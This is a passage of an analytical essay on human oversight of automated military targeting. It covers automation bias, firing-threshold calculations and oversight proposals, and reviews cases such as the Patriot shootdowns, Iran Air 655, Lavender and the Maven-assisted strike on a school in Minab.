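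More recent work complicates the advice that automation should provide information but not recommendations. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues had people manage simulated uncrewed vehicles with more or less background information, and with or without recommendations. People decided faster and more accurately with recommendations. Those without them seemed to examine the extra information more closely, but it improved decisions only when it came with a recommendation. Removing recommendations may therefore lead military operators to think more independently but make worse decisions.

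### What a label leaves undecided

The usual explanation for the difference is that a label leaves the operator to choose what to do. An operator who accepts the recommendation "fire" has nothing left to decide, while one who believes the label "rifle" still has to decide whether the man holding it is a threat.

Suppose a program wrongly labels 100 people as carrying rifles, and the operator believes 40 of the labels. Civilians in the area carry weapons too, so he has to judge what each of the 40 intends. If he wrongly sees hostile intent in one case out of ten, the bad labels lead to four wrongful strikes. If the program had instead recommended firing at the same 100 people and he had accepted 40 of the recommendations, there would have been 40 wrongful strikes.

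The real difference is probably smaller, because a false label can also distort the second judgement. Someone who believes a man is holding a rifle may mistake an ordinary movement for taking aim.

How much a soldier still has to decide after seeing a label also depends on the label's content. The Australian cadets' orders required hostile intent, so a label identifying someone as armed gave them only part of what they needed to decide, while the label "hostile" would have given them all of it. *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano) discusses future headsets that could show soldiers a binary threat assessment along with an estimate of the algorithm's uncertainty. The four-stage scheme classes this as interpreting information, not choosing an action, but a soldier with orders to shoot threats would see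 little difference between a threat label and a recommendation to shoot.

Orders can also turn a simple label into a recommendation. If a commander declares that everyone with a rifle in an evacuated valley is a combatant, the label "rifle" is enough to determine what the operator does, even though the software hasn't changed.

This may help explain why labels had so little effect in Australia when Holbrook and colleagues' robot had so much. Like the labels, the robot gave an identification, but identifying a symbol as "enemy" nearly determined whether to launch the missile, and participants could no longer look at the symbol. The cadets could see for themselves what their labels described. A label may well be as influential as a recommendation when the operator can't check it and it determines the action.

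How hard an object is to classify probably matters too. In the experiments in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people sorted shapes into categories with the help of automated cues. Even valid cues generally didn't make their decisions more efficient, but the cues clearly helped when the shapes were hard to classify. Labels may likewise have more influence at dusk or through smoke, when operators are also least able to notice a wrong label.

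### Approval and veto mode in experiments

Separate experiments have compared approval mode with veto mode. Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002), in *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity*, had 12 people control one, two or four simulated drones in a search for targets. Participants worked manually, in approval mode and in veto mode, with an aid that was right either 95 or 100 percent of the time. Approval mode had some clear performance advantages over the other two.

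This supports JAPCC's preference for approval mode and suggests that less automation isn't always better, since manual control did worse too. But 12 people is a very small sample, especially since only some of them had an aid that ever made mistakes. They also didn't have to approve hundreds of proposals a day, when approval is most likely to become a habit.

Labels and recommendations differ little in veto mode, because classifying something as hostile already selects the action. Software that just labels objects can preserve the operator's choice only if nothing happens until the operator acts.

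### Why a reliable machine's rare errors are hard to catch

In Rovira and colleagues' experiment, the difference between recommendations and information depended on how reliable the aid was. This suggests that people check reliable machines less, so a larger share of the machines' errors may get through. Onnasch and Wickens note that operators sometimes rely too much on highly reliable automation because it has worked for a long time before its first failure.

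Even an operator who does check may have good reason to doubt her own conclusion. Suppose she can tell targets from other objects 90 percent of the time, and her mistakes are unrelated to the machine's. If the machine is right 65 percent of the time, she will be right in 83 percent of their disagreements and should usually trust herself. If the machine is right 99 percent of the time, it will be right in 92 percent of their disagreements, so she will make fewer mistakes by deferring to it when she has no other evidence. But in about nine of every 1,000 cases, she will then defer when she was right and the machine was wrong, which is when the army needed her to object.

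Experimental evidence for this effect is weaker than the theory suggests. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), 193 people chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions. An automated aid recommended one, and they could accept or reject its advice. The aid was 65 percent reliable for some participants and 90 percent for others. One display showed the scores the aid gave each vehicle, and a more detailed one also showed how it had calculated them. With the detailed display, people rejected 76 percent of the less reliable aid's wrong recommendations and 65 percent of the more reliable aid's. Reliability made no significant difference with the simpler display or across the whole experiment.

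Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the detailed display didn't help people catch the reliable aid's mistakes, possibly because people who trusted the aid didn't study the extra detail. It did help people with the less reliable aid, who became better at accepting its correct advice.

Even if we take the difference between 76 and 65 percent at face value, the more reliable machine can still be safer. Suppose one machine gives 350 wrong recommendations in 1,000 and its operators accept 24 percent of them, so 84 errors get through. If another gives 100 wrong recommendations in 1,000 and its operators accept 35 percent of them, only 35 get through. The second machine is the better choice, although its operators catch a smaller share of its errors. An army that relies on those operators to catch the machine's errors should expect them to miss more than a third.

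People rely on a machine's track record most when that record is consistent. When the researchers randomly mixed cues of different reliability in the second shape-sorting experiment, reliability affected performance less, and whether each cue was correct affected it more.

The problem probably applies to labels as well as recommendations, which limits what we can infer from the Australian result. The cadets quickly learned that the labels were often wrong. An operator who has spent months with a program that identifies vehicles correctly 99 times in 100 will have learned to trust its labels, and might not check when it misidentifies a school bus as a rocket launcher. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest setting the software's reliability at 80 percent in future experiments. That would be more realistic, but would still produce two or three errors in every dozen labels. To find out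 how often people catch an error that occurs once in 500 labels, researchers would need each participant to look at thousands of labels.

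## Whether the cost of errors justifies more automation in defence

Operators accept some of a reliable machine's errors even when they can check its advice. Whether an armed force can tolerate this depends on the consequences of each error, and supporters of automated air and missile defence base their case on those consequences. A ship's crew that fires at a flock of birds it has mistaken for a missile wastes an interceptor, but a crew that mistakes a missile for birds may lose the ship. A mistaken attack on a person kills someone who should have been spared. So deferring to the machine might be sensible on the ship and very wrong in a town, even if the two machines are equally accurate.

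### The firing threshold

A short calculation makes the argument more precise. Let p be the probability that an object is a real target, F the cost of a false alarm (firing at something that isn't a target) and M the cost of a miss (failing to fire at something that is). Firing is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. Holding fire is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × M. Firing is the cheaper choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which is true whenever p is above

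**p\* = F / (F + M)**

This firing threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so the units don't matter. The formula assumes that correct decisions have zero cost and that a shot at a real target always works.

Suppose a ship alone on an empty sea detects what may be an anti-ship missile. If a wasted interceptor is a loss of 1 and a hit on the ship is a loss of 200, the crew should fire when the probability of a missile exceeds 1/201, or about 0.5 percent, even though the object is almost certainly harmless at that point. If the ship is under a busy air route, a false alarm could mean shooting down an airliner. With that loss set at 300 and a hit on the ship still at 200, the threshold rises to 300/500, or 60 percent. For a strike on a suspected fighter, suppose that killing the wrong man is a loss of 100 and letting a real fighter escape is a loss of 5. The threshold is then 100/105,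 or about 95 percent.

These numbers are invented, and an officer could reasonably dispute them. If the suspected fighter is about to set off a bomb in a market, M might be 100 instead of 5, which would lower the threshold to 50 percent. The legal presumption of civilian status also limits how far anyone can adjust the numbers, although the law doesn't set the percentage of doubt that triggers it.

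### When an alarm is enough

An operator has to compare the threshold with the probability that an alarm is right, which can be much lower than the machine's accuracy suggests. Suppose an aid raises the alarm for 90 percent of real targets and for 10 percent of other objects, and one object in ten is a real target. Out of 1,000 objects, it raises the alarm for 90 of the 100 real targets and for 90 of the 900 others. Bayes' rule, which combines the aid's accuracy with how common targets are, gives the probability that an alarm is right:

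**P(target | alarm) = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 50%**

An even chance is far above the threshold on the empty sea, a little below it under the air route and far below it for the suspected fighter. Only the crew on the empty sea should fire on the alarm alone. The total cost of errors over 1,000 objects shows how much is at stake:

| Situation | F | M | Threshold | Cost of firing at every alarm | Cost of never firing |
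|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship on an empty sea | 1 | 200 | 0.5% | 2,090 | 20,000 |
| Same ship, airliners nearby | 300 | 200 | 60% | 29,000 | 20,000 |
| Strike on a suspected fighter | 100 | 5 | 95% | 9,050 | 500 |

In the empty-sea case, ten of the 820 objects for which the aid stays silent are real missiles, or 1.2 percent. That is also above the threshold, so on these numbers the crew should ignore the aid and fire at everything. But no ship carries 1,000 interceptors, and one wasted now may be needed ten minutes later. A realistic F would include that risk. Once F is above about 2.5, the crew should hold fire when the aid is silent but still fire at every alarm.

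An independent operator can make up for an unreliable alarm. If the operator is as accurate as the aid and makes unrelated mistakes, agreement between the two raises the probability of a real target from 50 to 90 percent. That is enough to justify firing under the air route, but the unit would need more evidence to fire at the suspected fighter.

The operator's second opinion adds much less if the operator tends to defer to the machine. An operator who automatically approves half of the alarms and judges the other half independently raises the probability only to 63 percent. One who approves every alarm leaves it at 50 percent, although the log records that a person and a machine agreed. Deference therefore does the most harm when the decision to fire depends on the operator's independent judgment.

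The case for firing on the alarm also holds when the aid's accuracy is quite uncertain, as long as the sea is empty. Accuracy can drop sharply when an army moves a system to new surroundings. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the American think tank ARI, gives the example that a model trained on overhead images of Houston would do poorly on images of Russia or Germany. If the aid's false alarm rate tripled to 30 percent, only a quarter of its alarms would be right. The ship's crew should still fire, but the case for striking the suspected fighter would be even weaker.

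If only one object in 2,000 is a missile in peacetime, however, fewer than one alarm in 200 is right, which is below even the 0.5 percent threshold. Then the same crew with the same weapon should not fire on the alarm alone, so an armed force can't settle when it buys the system whether the cost of errors justifies more automation.

A better machine could in principle reach the threshold for a strike on a person. With the same 90 percent hit rate, the aid would need a false alarm rate of no more than 0.5 percent. *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), by the retired American general Eric Wesley and the defence technology executive Aaron Poynton, reports that a young soldier could qualify as a tank gunner by telling friend from foe on 80 percent of flash cards, whereas experimental algorithms reached about 98.8 percent on recognition tasks. But even if an algorithm were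 98.8 percent accurate in battle, for both targets and other objects, only about 90 percent of its alarms would be right when one object in ten was a target. Under the invented costs above, that would not be enough to justify killing someone on the alarm alone.

### The cost of waiting

The calculation so far leaves out reaction time. Cummings points out in Technology and Society that even a fully attentive person takes about half a second to see a problem and act on it. A missile flying at the speed of sound covers about 170 metres in that time. She gives this lag as the reason some defensive systems are authorised to launch by themselves.

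Suppose the crew could find out for certain what the object is, but only by waiting. On the empty sea, firing immediately after an alarm has an expected cost of 0.5, because there is an even chance of wasting an interceptor. Waiting avoids that cost but gives a real missile more time to get through. With a ship worth 200 at stake, waiting is worthwhile only if it makes a real missile less than half a percentage point more likely to hit, so the crew should hardly ever wait, even to be certain.

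Waiting affects the strike against the suspected fighter very differently. The unit shouldn't fire on the alarm alone, so if it doesn't check, it has to let him go. If he escapes during the check, the unit is no worse off than if it had held fire from the start. A lack of time to check is therefore a reason to let him go rather than to kill him on the alarm alone.

The same reasoning applies under the air route, where it is much harder to accept. If the crew can't check in time, then by this calculation they should hold fire, despite an even chance that a missile is heading for them. Urgency limits how much evidence they can gather, but it can't lower the threshold for firing, because an airliner's passengers matter just as much when time is short.

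An operator who has no time to check anything can also make matters worse. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that rubber-stamping slows the system down without making it safer. On the empty sea, that is a good reason to remove the approval step. In an attack on people, removing it would save time but leave the evidence just as weak. The article also suggests slowing the system or narrowing its scope until a person can really review its output, which makes more sense for such attacks.

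### Proposals that treat defence differently

Several recent proposals would treat missile defence more leniently than other uses of force. ARI wants Congress to require a minimum time for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, with "categorical exclusions" for defensive systems that must act without delay. Commanders could also waive the minimum when a mission required it, provided they notified Congress.

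A bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026), has a similar exemption. It covers AI-enabled systems as well as autonomous weapons, and would require the Pentagon to identify the people responsible for each use of force. A person would have to oversee, approve or otherwise take part in any decision to kill with such a system. For the first five years, commanders or operators would also have to check each target against a source that isn't purely AI-generated. These requirements wouldn't apply to American missile defence or other systems designed to intercept weapons used against the United States or its forces.

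The argument about the consequences of errors doesn't justify the whole exemption. A crew with seconds to react may have no time to consult a second source. But the Pentagon can decide before the ship sails who will be responsible for authorising, supervising and stopping its missile defences. That requirement wouldn't delay their use, so the argument gives no reason to drop it.

The other proposals set different limits. A month earlier, Representative Tom Barrett, one of the bill's sponsors, had offered an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) that restricted only "offensive lethal force" by autonomous weapons. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would require senior approval for certain "high-consequence actions" involving AI, according to MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use*. Wesley and Poynton want the standard to vary with risk, with the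 strictest review for systems that operate in populated areas or select human targets.

Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, focuses on whether an action can be undone. He would let a machine collect more sensor data or move to a new position by itself, but require a person to authorise any strike that risks irreversible harm. If the authorisation didn't arrive in time, the system would abort. This works well for his example, a loitering munition near protected civilian infrastructure, because holding fire there does little harm. In missile defence, however, aborting could let a missile sink a ship, which is as irreversible as a mistaken strike.

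After a UN conference in Geneva in November 2026, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) urged states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The conference agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on such weapons, but gave no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

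### What the word "defensive" leaves out

Calling a weapon "defensive" describes its purpose but gives little indication of who might die if it makes a mistake. An automated gun defending a base against people on the access road could respond to a false alarm by killing a family in a car, while a mistake in an offensive attack on an unattended radar in a desert might harm no one.

Missile defences can also kill people. Wesley and Poynton recount that American Patriot batteries fired on coalition aircraft in two incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three crew members. In 1988, the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down. The House bill would exempt every American missile defence system, whatever it fires at. ARI's proposal has a related problem, because it cites the Patriot shootings among its main evidence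 that human supervision fails under time pressure, yet its exclusion would probably cover systems like Patriot.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the machine has mistaken for a threat. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) similarly argues that the hazard of automation in general depends on both the task and the surroundings, so a self-driving car is far less dangerous on a closed track than on a crowded street. For a weapon, the hazard depends on what it is meant to hit and who else is nearby. The ICRC's line covers only what the weapon is meant to hit. A system that targets missiles doesn't directly target people, but it could kill the passengers of an airliner that it mistakes for a missile.

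Nearby airliners raise the threshold to 60 percent only if every false alarm is an airliner. Suppose one false alarm in 50 is an airliner and the others are birds or waves. The average cost of a false alarm is then about 7, and the threshold is a little over 3 percent. The alarm again justifies firing, even though the crew would shoot down almost two airliners for every 90 missiles they engaged. A navy fighting for its survival might accept that, but the public probably wouldn't. A quick check that only rules out airliners would remove nearly all of the cost of false alarms, even if the crew still couldn't tell a missile from a bird.

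The calculation also treats each shot separately, although a machine's mistakes may come in groups. Scharre warns that a faulty autonomous weapon could keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition, and that other weapons of the same type could fail at the same time. If a fault makes the software classify every aircraft on a particular route as a missile, the second false alarm may come seconds after the first. An operator who has to approve each shot might miss the first mistake but stop before the second, which is a reason to keep a person involved even if they add little to any single decision.

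The calculation also supports automation in attacks on people, if the machine can block a strike but can't start one. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) sets out the possible errors when either the operator or the machine can prevent an attack. A protected person comes to harm only if both fail to recognise the protection. A legitimate target escapes if either wrongly sees it as protected, but by the invented figures a wrongful killing is 20 times as serious as an escape. An operator who defers too readily to such a machine will mostly err by sparing people.

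### Who sets the threshold

The operator may have no say in the balance between false alarms and missed targets. A detector typically gives each object a score and raises the alarm when the score is above a cutoff. The aid described above catches 90 percent of targets, with a 10 percent false alarm rate. With a stricter cutoff, the same detector might catch 59 percent of targets, with a 1 percent false alarm rate. Among 1,000 objects, 100 of them targets, it would raise 9 false alarms instead of 90 and miss 41 targets instead of 10.

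If the crew or unit fires at every alarm, the stricter threshold lowers the cost of errors in strikes on suspected fighters from 9,050 to 1,105, but raises it on the empty sea from 2,090 to 8,209. Neither setting is right for both situations, and an operator who sees only "target" or "no target" can't tell which one the software is using. *Removable Defects* (2026), a paper on when an automated system should act and when it should escalate a task, calls the threshold "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant." It concludes that a system whose threshold can't change with the stakes is badly built.

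Douer and Meyer note that the values behind such a cutoff can be those of the operator, the designer or the organisation using the system. An engineer who never sees a target may therefore change how many civilians die by moving the cutoff. Wesley and Poynton would have commanders set the confidence threshold. This at least gives the choice to someone who may know whether the area is inhabited, provided the commander understands what the number means. Even a seemingly strict demand for "90 percent confidence" would be too low for a strike on a suspected fighter, given the values used here for each kind of error.

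The people who choose the threshold are also not equally exposed to the two kinds of error. A missed missile could kill the ship's crew, whereas a false alarm could kill the passengers of an airliner. A captain may sincerely judge a hit on the ship to be much worse than 200, which would lower the threshold, and the passengers put at risk aren't there to object. A government can correct for this by setting the rules in advance, when nobody is under attack, although it may also value its own sailors more than foreign passengers.

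Better records would help people judge whether a threshold was right. The House bill would require the Pentagon to report how far its safeguards had prevented or delayed the use of force, but not how many of the prevented attacks would have been mistakes. Without that number, Congress would know roughly how much the safeguards had hindered military operations but not how many lives they had saved.

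### A justified shift of authority is still a shift

Suppose the crew on the empty sea presses the button at every alarm, for the reasons given above. Anyone who knows when the alarm sounds can then predict every shot, so the human share in Douer and Meyer's model is zero. The captain has formal authority, but the machine determines which objects the ship fires at. Even if this is the best available arrangement, the cost argument can't show that the crew still makes the decision.

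Officials who say that humans always decide what to shoot tend to blur this difference. If a person can't meaningfully verify the machine's decision and the review can't be made genuine, the article in The Cipher Brief instead recommends admitting that the decision is "effectively autonomous" and designing the controls and accountability to suit. For the ship, that would mean relying less on the sailor at the button and more on testing, on limits to where and when the system may fire, and on whoever approved those limits.

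Some human control can remain after this shift. The captain can't judge each missile but can judge whether the sea is empty, whether an attack is likely and whether the system should be on. These judgements determine whether the threshold is 0.5 percent or 60 percent and how often an alarm will be right, so they may matter more than any approval at the console. This resembles Wood's view that people can exercise control by choosing the conditions in which a weapon operates. Such control works only if the captain can learn that an airliner is approaching and stop the system before it fires.

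An exception justified for defence could also spread to situations where the justification no longer holds. ARI cites research by Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts to argue that decades of automated air defence have gradually made it normal for operators to approve a machine's decisions. It warns that armed forces are now taking newer and less predictable software from air defence into cities and ground combat. It is hard to establish how much one practice caused the other. But an operator who has learned on a ship that hesitation is dangerous may well carry the habit of acting quickly into a job where the alarms are about people.

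### Killing people on a machine's advice

Some people reject the comparison when a human life is at stake. Don Beyer, the main sponsor of the House bill, believes no machine should ever have the power to decide on its own to kill a person, according to *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation* (2026), a press release from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. Vice President JD Vance told Air Force Academy graduates in May that "decisions over life and death must be made by humans and not machines", Wesley and Poynton report.

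This objection has to be about how someone reaches the decision to kill. On this view, a person whom an army is considering killing has a claim to have another human consider whether there is good reason to do it, and a low error rate can't replace that. The objection can't just be that the cost of a wrongful killing, F, is extremely high. If F were infinite, the threshold for firing would be 100 percent certainty, and since nobody in war is ever completely certain, no human could lawfully or morally fire at anyone either.

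Wesley and Poynton reply that the law of war protects human life and attaches no special value to a person pulling the trigger. They add that a deadly mistake is just as bad when a person makes it. Suppose a well-tested machine would wrongly kill nine people in a campaign in which careful human reviewers would wrongly kill 20. Insisting on the reviewers would mean accepting 11 more wrongful deaths for the sake of the principle, which is a lot to ask of the people who would die. But nobody has shown that a machine can achieve this in a real war, and armed forces that expect such results have a strong incentive to believe in them too early. Better testing could establish whether machines make fewer deadly mistakes, but not whether the principle is worth the additional deaths.

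Wesley and Poynton also read the bill's missile-defence exemption as an admission that the need for human approval depends on context. That is true of approval in general, but it doesn't refute Beyer's principle, which concerns decisions to kill people. Intercepting an uncrewed missile isn't such a decision. The principle and the exemption conflict only when an exempt system deliberately fires at a crewed target, such as an attacking aircraft, which the bill's wording seems to allow.

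Beyer and Vance discussed machines that decide, whereas a decision support system only advises. Whether their principle rules out a particular use of targeting software therefore depends on what the officer does before approving the strike. The principle gives no reason to object if the officer studies a proposed target for ten minutes, looks for evidence that the man is a civilian and then orders the strike. It does apply if the officer approves a name after 20 seconds because the software is usually right, since no person has then considered whether there was good reason to kill that man.

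## What happened when armed forces used these systems

For decades, armed forces have let machines identify or propose targets, and investigators and reporters have reconstructed some of the worst failures. These cases involve pressures that no laboratory can reproduce, such as a missile that may be a minute away or a government that wants a thousand targets hit in a day. But unlike the experiments, they include no record of the operator's first answer.

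### Patriot batteries in the invasion of Iraq

The Patriot is an American air defence system whose radar and software detect and classify objects in the sky. Its semi-automatic setting is an approval mode and its automatic setting is a veto mode, and crews can change between them with a single switch. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing the Tornado's crew of two and the F-18's pilot. The Army asked the laboratory of Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked on the system since the late 1970s, to find out what had gone wrong. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) is his inside account.

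The software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the crew thought they were about to be hit. A British board of inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide. They could query the aircraft electronically, but its identification transponder was probably not working. The board also found that the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as it changed course.

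Missing a real missile could have killed the crew, which was a reason for a low firing threshold. But Iraq's air force stayed on the ground throughout the invasion, while many coalition aircraft were flying. An alarm about an Iraqi anti-radiation missile was therefore very likely to be false, however good the software was in general. The crew's training gave them little reason to consider how unlikely a real attack was.

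After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted another check before each shot. They left the software in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. The system shot down the F-18 under this arrangement. Electromagnetic interference caused it to report a ballistic missile that didn't exist. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare to fire, but the batteries under him were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found no ballistic missile and homed in on the F-18.

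The director gave an order whose effect he either didn't know or had forgotten in the rush. He never agreed to fire, so it would be misleading to say he deferred to the machine's advice. He had formal authority, which the standby arrangement was supposed to protect, but he lacked human control because he didn't know what the system would do next and so couldn't make an informed decision.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because he hadn't stopped the engagement after launch, when the board believed he had enough evidence to do so. Hawley thinks the board was judging with hindsight. He believes the crews in both incidents did what the Army had trained them to do, and he doubts the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had hit an F-18.

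The causes went back to Patriot's design, which adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear warheads at the edge of space, where there is little else to shoot at by mistake. Patriot operates in much more crowded airspace, and when the Army first fielded it in 1984, the guidance for crews was not to use automatic mode. That changed after crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, despite reports of close calls with friendly aircraft. The Army then reduced its crews' training and experience and held that they should trust the system without question.

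Hawley had warned about the risks in an unpublished 1992 paper. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) attributes the friendly-fire shootdowns to misclassified tracks. It also explains that a crew that only supervises is a weak safeguard because operators lose track of the situation and their skills decay. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for the Army's study, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

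Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. The conclusion is more persuasive for veto mode than for approval mode, although an operator who approves by rote may be no better a safeguard than a poorly trained one with a veto.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. About seven minutes later, the ship fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The captain gave the order after the aircraft did not answer radio warnings.

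The ship's Aegis system, which combines radar, displays and weapons control, had tracked the airliner correctly. According to the US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, the recorded data showed an aircraft climbing steadily along a commercial route and transmitting a civilian code. Yet crew members told the captain that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards them.

The case doesn't fit very well as either a warning about automated weapons or an example of algorithm aversion. Some people cite it as the first, and others cite it as the second because the machine had the right data and the crew believed something else.

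Aegis did contribute to the mistake. One console picked up a military transponder code, which the crew attributed to the approaching aircraft. Investigators thought the code probably came from a military plane on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because the operator had left the console aimed at the airfield. The large screens showed the aircraft's position but not its altitude, so the crew had to watch changing numbers on a small display to tell whether it was climbing. Some later analysts also suspect a mix-up over track numbers. The software gave the airliner a new number and reused its old one for another plane, so anyone who asked about the old number could have received an answer about the wrong aircraft.

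These are serious design faults, but Aegis did not recommend firing, so the crew was not following bad advice when it shot down the aircraft. The crew was not showing an aversion to the machine's advice either, because Aegis did not identify the aircraft as an airliner, and the crew members who misread the altitude did not know that their readings differed from the system's.

The crew also discounted a correct warning from an officer, who told the captain that the aircraft might be commercial. The captain acknowledged the warning, but the attack went ahead. The investigators blamed stress, fixation on the task and an unconscious distortion of the data to fit what the crew expected. Once someone had identified the aircraft as an F-14, the crew treated that as the default. This supports the critics' premise about defaults, but it also shows that people can create a dangerous default with little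 help from a machine.

### Lavender and the 20-second check

In April 2024, +972 Magazine published an investigation of Lavender, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said the software rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group and at one point marked as many as 37,000 of them. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites the magazine's finding that personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for the system.

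Officers told the magazine that they might spend about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a bombing, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. That check could reveal a mistake only if the software had selected a woman. It wouldn't reveal that a man had been selected because he shared a fighter's name or had been given a fighter's old phone. The officers didn't have to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the software had selected someone.

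The Israeli army rejected this account. It said that it doesn't use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. The two sides flatly disagree about what the software does, but they may disagree less about the review. The army was describing its rules and the officers were describing their work, and people can spend 20 seconds on each name even where the rules require independent examination. Outsiders can't settle this without the targeting records, which the army hasn't published.

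According to +972, the reported error rate of about 10 percent came from the army's own check of several hundred of Lavender's names. The army approved the use of Lavender's lists after that check, roughly two weeks into the war. If this is right, commanders knew the approximate error rate before officers began approving names in large numbers, and had decided that the lists were accurate enough to use. An officer who followed the list wasn't necessarily overestimating its accuracy.

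A Washington Post report from December 2024 supports the same conclusion. It said the army had previously wanted two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a prediction from Lavender, but reduced this to one at the start of the war. It also said commanders had become willing to accept many more civilian deaths for each militant killed. On this account, the main problem was the errors and deaths that commanders were prepared to accept, and a more sceptical officer checking the predictions would have changed little.

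Keating writes that Lavender's errors contributed to the high number of civilian casualties. That is plausible, but the number of deaths doesn't show how much the errors contributed. A bomb that kills a correctly identified fighter at home may also kill his family and neighbours. Those deaths result from commanders' decisions about what was proportionate, and would have happened even if Lavender had made no mistakes.

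### Maven and the pace of the war with Iran

The American and Israeli attack on Iran began on 28 February 2026. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that the attack hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, and 13,000 by the end of the first month. According to Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, American defence officials credit Maven with helping them identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours, and say it processes about six million pages of text a day.

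Maven can suggest targets, help rank them and help choose munitions (Albergotti, 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). It is less clear how many of the first day's targets came from AI. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays earlier reports that Claude, Anthropic's language model, suggested roughly 1,000 targets that day from within Maven. Albergotti's sources say Claude had a smaller role, scanning and summarising documents. They also say that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, while fixed sites come from lists that analysts have built over decades.

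Striking a thousand targets in a day means striking one every 86 seconds on average, but the targets can be reviewed much earlier. Analysts may have studied a fixed site for years, and reviewers would normally look at it again 24 to 48 hours before the attack. The first day's total therefore doesn't show how long anyone spent examining a particular building.

The later figures may be more worrying, because planners have months to prepare for the opening day of a war but have to find and check many of the later targets while it is going on. If American and Israeli forces had hit a little over 2,000 targets after four days and 13,000 after a month, they averaged roughly 400 a day in between, though the two counts may not cover exactly the same forces.

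Former officials told O'Connor that the systems largely worked as programmed, and that the people using them may be unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said that armed forces mainly used such systems to generate as many valuable targets as possible. His account supports the critics' suspicion that armies will use the time they save for more targets.

### The school in Minab

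On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. Satellite pictures show that by 2017 it was walled off from the base and had separate entrances, and that by 2018 it had brightly painted walls and a football pitch.

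In the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which carries reporting by Bloomberg, officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation describe how the school became a target. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that was not connected to the main targeting database. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, according to The Decoder, and its replacement is years behind schedule. People reviewed the site several times without updating the entry. The site was entered into Maven as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven recommended it as one of the targets for the first day.

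So the machine's recommendation was based on a label that people had written years before. In March, lawmakers asked whether a human had verified the target, Air Force Times reported. Several people may well have verified it by comparing it with the record and finding that the two agreed. But if the mistake came from the record, that comparison couldn't reveal it.

Albergotti notes that an internet search, or a comparison of new and old satellite pictures, might have prevented the strike on the school, and that even Iranian business listings included it. But staff may not have had time to check. In earlier conflicts, they had taken hours to prepare a list of proposed targets. Before the attack on Iran, they used Maven to do much of that work in several minutes. Officials said that the government's demand for an overwhelming assault had shortened the time for finalising targets.

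Some staff at US Central Command, which carried out the strike, expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why. If they took the absence of a warning as a sign that the intelligence was sound, they made a typical error of omission. Palantir says it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for identifying its deficiencies, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both accounts could be true, because software can work as its contract specifies while its users wrongly believe it does more.

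In the earliest detailed account, from March, Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed human analysts for missing the changes at the site, a mistake they said AI would be unlikely to make. They were right about where the error started, but that doesn't explain why nobody caught it later. The officials who described the investigation in September say that too much reliance on Maven was one of the reasons. They are closer to the evidence than Albergotti's sources were, but they are also unnamed, and nobody outside the government can compare their account with the full report. Pentagon officials planned to hold the report until after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

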